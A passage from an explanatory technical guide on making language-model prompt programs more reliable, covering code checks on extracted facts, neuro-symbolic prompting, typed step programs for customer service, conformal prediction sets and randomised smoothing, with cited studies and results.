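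| Apologises | No | "Sorry, but this is your fault" contains the word "sorry" |
| Promises no compensation | No | "We'll make it up to you" contains no obvious keyword |
| Polite | No | Readers may disagree |

A reply can pass all four exact checks and still mislead the customer. "Order 4471 will not arrive on 14 March" contains the right order number and date but wrongly says the order won't arrive that day. The developer could have code write the delivery sentence from the shop's records and ask the model only for the apology. The date would then be as reliable as the records, though the apology could still contradict it.

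### Facts from the model, reasoning from code

Many prompts ask a model both to read something and to reason about it. A developer can separate the two by having the model extract facts and a symbolic program draw the conclusion. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker et al., 2025) calls this neuro-symbolic prompting.

One of Stein and colleagues' benchmarks, CLUTRR, asks how two people in a short story are related. If the model extracts "Ruth is Anna's mother" and "Tom is Ruth's brother", code can apply the rule that a mother's brother is an uncle. They compared this hybrid approach with asking Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to reason step by step in words. The hybrid's accuracy stayed high as the questions required more steps, while the plain prompt fell behind. The hybrid also did better on CLEVR, a set of questions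 about pictures of simple objects.

If the code is correct, it guarantees a right answer only when the model extracts every necessary fact correctly, because the code can't recover a fact that the model misread. The chance of a right answer is therefore at least the chance that all the extracted facts are right. With ten facts, each right 98% of the time independently, that minimum is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

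Most of the errors Stein and colleagues describe are of this kind. In one CLEVR picture, the model mistook a metal cylinder for a rubber one, and the code then gave "rubber" as the answer. The extracted facts made the mistake easy to find. In a CLUTRR example, however, the model extracted the right facts, but the program had no rule that led from them to an answer.

Sometimes the program needs facts that the input does not show. In a third benchmark, the task is to identify a plant's species from a photo of a leaf, using a decision tree based on the leaf's edge, shape and texture. The prompted model scored 31 percentage points below a system with an extractor trained on the dataset. But when the two disagreed and the trained system got the species right, most human judges rejected the trained system's description of the leaf's edge and shape. The judges barely agreed with each other on texture.

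#### Checking the extraction

Code can check some properties of an extraction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes programs that combine small fine-tuned models with symbolic code. Code checks each step's output against a rule, which Bhat calls a contract. A deterministic contract guarantees a property, while an empirical one catches only some violations.

In one step, a model decides which terms in a text to expand using a fixed dictionary. Code then confirms that all the original words remain in order and that every addition comes from the dictionary. This guarantees that the model has not invented or dropped anything. But if the dictionary lists two meanings of "MS", the model may still choose the wrong one.

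Bhat is especially strict about the step that reads the input, because later steps treat its output as true and cannot detect its mistakes. Any text it extracts must appear word for word in the source. This rule keeps the step from inventing text, but the step can still misread what is there. If a customer writes "Please do not cancel order 4471", the extract "cancel order 4471" passes the check even though it reverses the request.

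A program can also be wrong even when its types are right. Bhat's method searches for a good arrangement of steps and allows only arrangements whose types fit together. With four layers, there are about 10²⁷ of these. When the method searched by comparing results with known answers, the median program scored 65.6%. When it drew type-correct programs at random, the median was 17.5%, and at least a quarter scored zero.

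#### Typed programs for customer service

In a later paper with the same title, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) built a program from records of a strong model's successful work. Each of its 37 typed steps calls Granite-4.2-8B, a small IBM model, and uses code to check the output. The program writes a plan for another model to follow on some tasks, and checks each action the model proposes on others. For example, it blocks a change to an order unless every value comes from a record or the customer's words.

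The tests of the program covered simulated customer service for a phone company and a shop, and a benchmark that requires finding the right tool in a large collection. The table shows success rates with and without the program.

| Model | Phone company | Shop | Tool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-8B | 43.0% → 91.2% | 77.2% → 82.5% | 28.4% → 42.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 47.4% → 94.4% | 75.4% → 82.5% | 42.1% → 50.5% |
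| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.8% → 93.3% | 64.0% → 83.3% | 45.3% → 45.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 51.8% → 93.3% | 79.8% → 79.8% | 33.7% → 54.7% |

The phone company's tasks were mostly troubleshooting, where success depends on checking the right things in the right order. No other method tested on these tasks exceeded 57.9%. One of those methods sampled five responses and had Granite choose the best, using about as many tokens as the program. It scored 55.3% with Lightning and 46.5% with Super. On the shop's tasks, it did as well as the program with Lightning and slightly better with Super.

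The gains were least consistent on tool search, where the model still had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. Most of the results come from a single run on about 100 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The program also used 4.7 to 9.8 times as much computation per task. Its builders created it from practice tasks that had the same tools and policies as the phone company and shop tests.

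A high score does not guarantee that a prompt program will behave correctly. Bhat and colleagues note that their checks cover specific properties of each step's output, not the safety of the whole system. Code can confirm that an order number matches a record, but it takes judgment to decide whether "I suppose so" counts as a customer's consent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertain answer into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It makes no assumptions about how the model works, but it needs a calibration set, a sample of inputs with known right answers.

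Suppose a prompt sorts complaints into categories, and the developer has 99 labelled complaints and wants 90% coverage. (Coverage here means how often the set contains the right answer, not the pass@n of earlier sections.)

1. For each labelled complaint, the developer records a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right category. A high score means the right category surprised the model.
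2. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new complaint, the software returns every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 30%. A complaint with probabilities of 62% for billing, 31% for delivery and 7% for other gets the set {billing, delivery}.

The proof assumes that the new complaint comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The set contains the right category if the score falls in one of the lowest 90 positions, which happens 90% of the time. In general, for n labelled inputs and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

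A weak model gets the same guarantee as a strong one, but its sets are larger. A yes/no program that always returned {yes, no} would always include the right answer but would be useless. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) examines next-token prediction, an extreme case where thousands of candidates can make the sets very large. For a free-text summary, there are too many candidates to list.

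The 90% is also an average over inputs. If 95% of complaints are in English and their sets contain the right category 93% of the time, coverage for the other 5% could be only 33% and the average would still be 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a version that calibrates each category separately, so the guarantee holds for every one. It also warns against removing calibration inputs that the model got wrong, because the remaining inputs would no longer resemble future ones.

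#### When the settings change

The proof requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. New kinds of customer or a change to the program can break this assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests what happens when only the temperature or the numerical precision of the weights changes after calibration.

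One experiment tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, aiming for answer sets that included the right answer 90% of the time. When the calibration and test settings matched, the sets included it 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case, even though the model, questions and method stayed the same.

Changing the temperature alone can do this. In the earlier yes/no example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of "no" from 27% to 12%. Suppose the developer calibrates at temperature 1 and gets a rule that includes every answer with a probability above 25%. At 0.5, the rule excludes "no" even when it is the correct answer.

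The size and direction of the error varied between models and datasets, so a developer cannot apply a fixed correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a cautious alternative in which the developer calibrates under every setting the program might use and keeps the most inclusive threshold. This restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the sets larger. It does not cover future model updates, so the developer would need to recalibrate after each one.

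### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the answer. It replaces the original program with one that makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the prompt on each and returns the most common answer. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version for text that alters the input by hiding some words and replacing them with similar ones.

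A simpler version, which only hides words, allows a short calculation. Suppose a complaint has 100 words, and each copy shows 10 of them, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If someone changes three words, a copy shows none of the changed words with probability

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 73%.

Those copies look exactly as they would have without the change, so the change can affect at most 27% of copies. If at least 80% of copies would have given the answer "billing", at least 52% still will, so "billing" wins the vote whichever three words changed and whatever replaced them. With four changed words, up to 35% of copies could be affected, and the guarantee no longer holds.

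The developer has to estimate the 80% by sampling. If 830 of 1,000 copies yield "billing", the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is above 80%. Stronger guarantees need many more samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models, and develops methods that need fewer. Its guarantees cover changes to images but not to text.

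Smoothing certifies one input at a time, so unlike conformal prediction, it assumes nothing about where future inputs come from. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the three words, but it covers only replaced words, so it does not apply when an attacker adds a paragraph of new instructions.

The certified answer may also be wrong. A program that always says "billing" would pass any test of this kind. In text, one word can reverse the meaning. If a customer changes "I did receive the refund" to "I never received the refund", the right answer may change. A certificate covering both versions guarantees that the program gives them the same answer, which would then be wrong for at least one. Smoothing suits tasks where the right answer depends on the text as a whole. It also requires a prompt that works with most of the words hidden.

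### How much of a prompt should become code?

The limits of these methods are a reason to move as much work as possible out of the prompt and into code, which a developer can read, test easily and sometimes prove correct for every input. Stein and colleagues argue that exact symbolic computation will always be more accurate and reliable than a neural approximation of it. It can also use fewer tokens. On the tax questions, Imprompt's stepwise strategy used a median of about 350 tokens per case, compared with 1,200 to 1,500 for the baseline strategy.

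Writing the procedure down is hard. On the phone company's tasks, a program the researchers wrote by hand raised Lightning's success rate from 47.4% to 68.4%. Revisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, made without the expert records, raised it to 75.4%. With a program built from those records, it reached 94.4%. The missing steps could be written as a program, but neither the researchers nor Claude had thought of them without the records.

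A stronger model may not need the program to score well. In Bhat's earlier experiments, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.3% on the same kind of phone company task with an ordinary prompt, while Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, scored 98.2% with a program. As models improve, the case for code will rest less on average accuracy and more on control. If code refuses every refund above $100, the limit holds no matter which model is used or how cleverly a customer words the request.

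For other tasks, no adequate program exists. Bhat and colleagues exclude summarisation and open-ended writing from their method because the quality of the result is a matter of judgement. Expressing such a task as code changes the task, as happened when the leaf benchmark required textures that people could not see.

Developers can combine code and a prompt in one task, using code for the steps where they know an exact rule. In the phone-number task, a customer might write "it's 555 0142, and the area code is 212". The regular expression would reject that, but a model can rewrite it as 212-555-0142, and the expression can then guarantee the format. Code can also confirm that every digit came from the message. It can't confirm that the model put the digits in the right order, so the software could show the number to the customer and ask whether it is correct.
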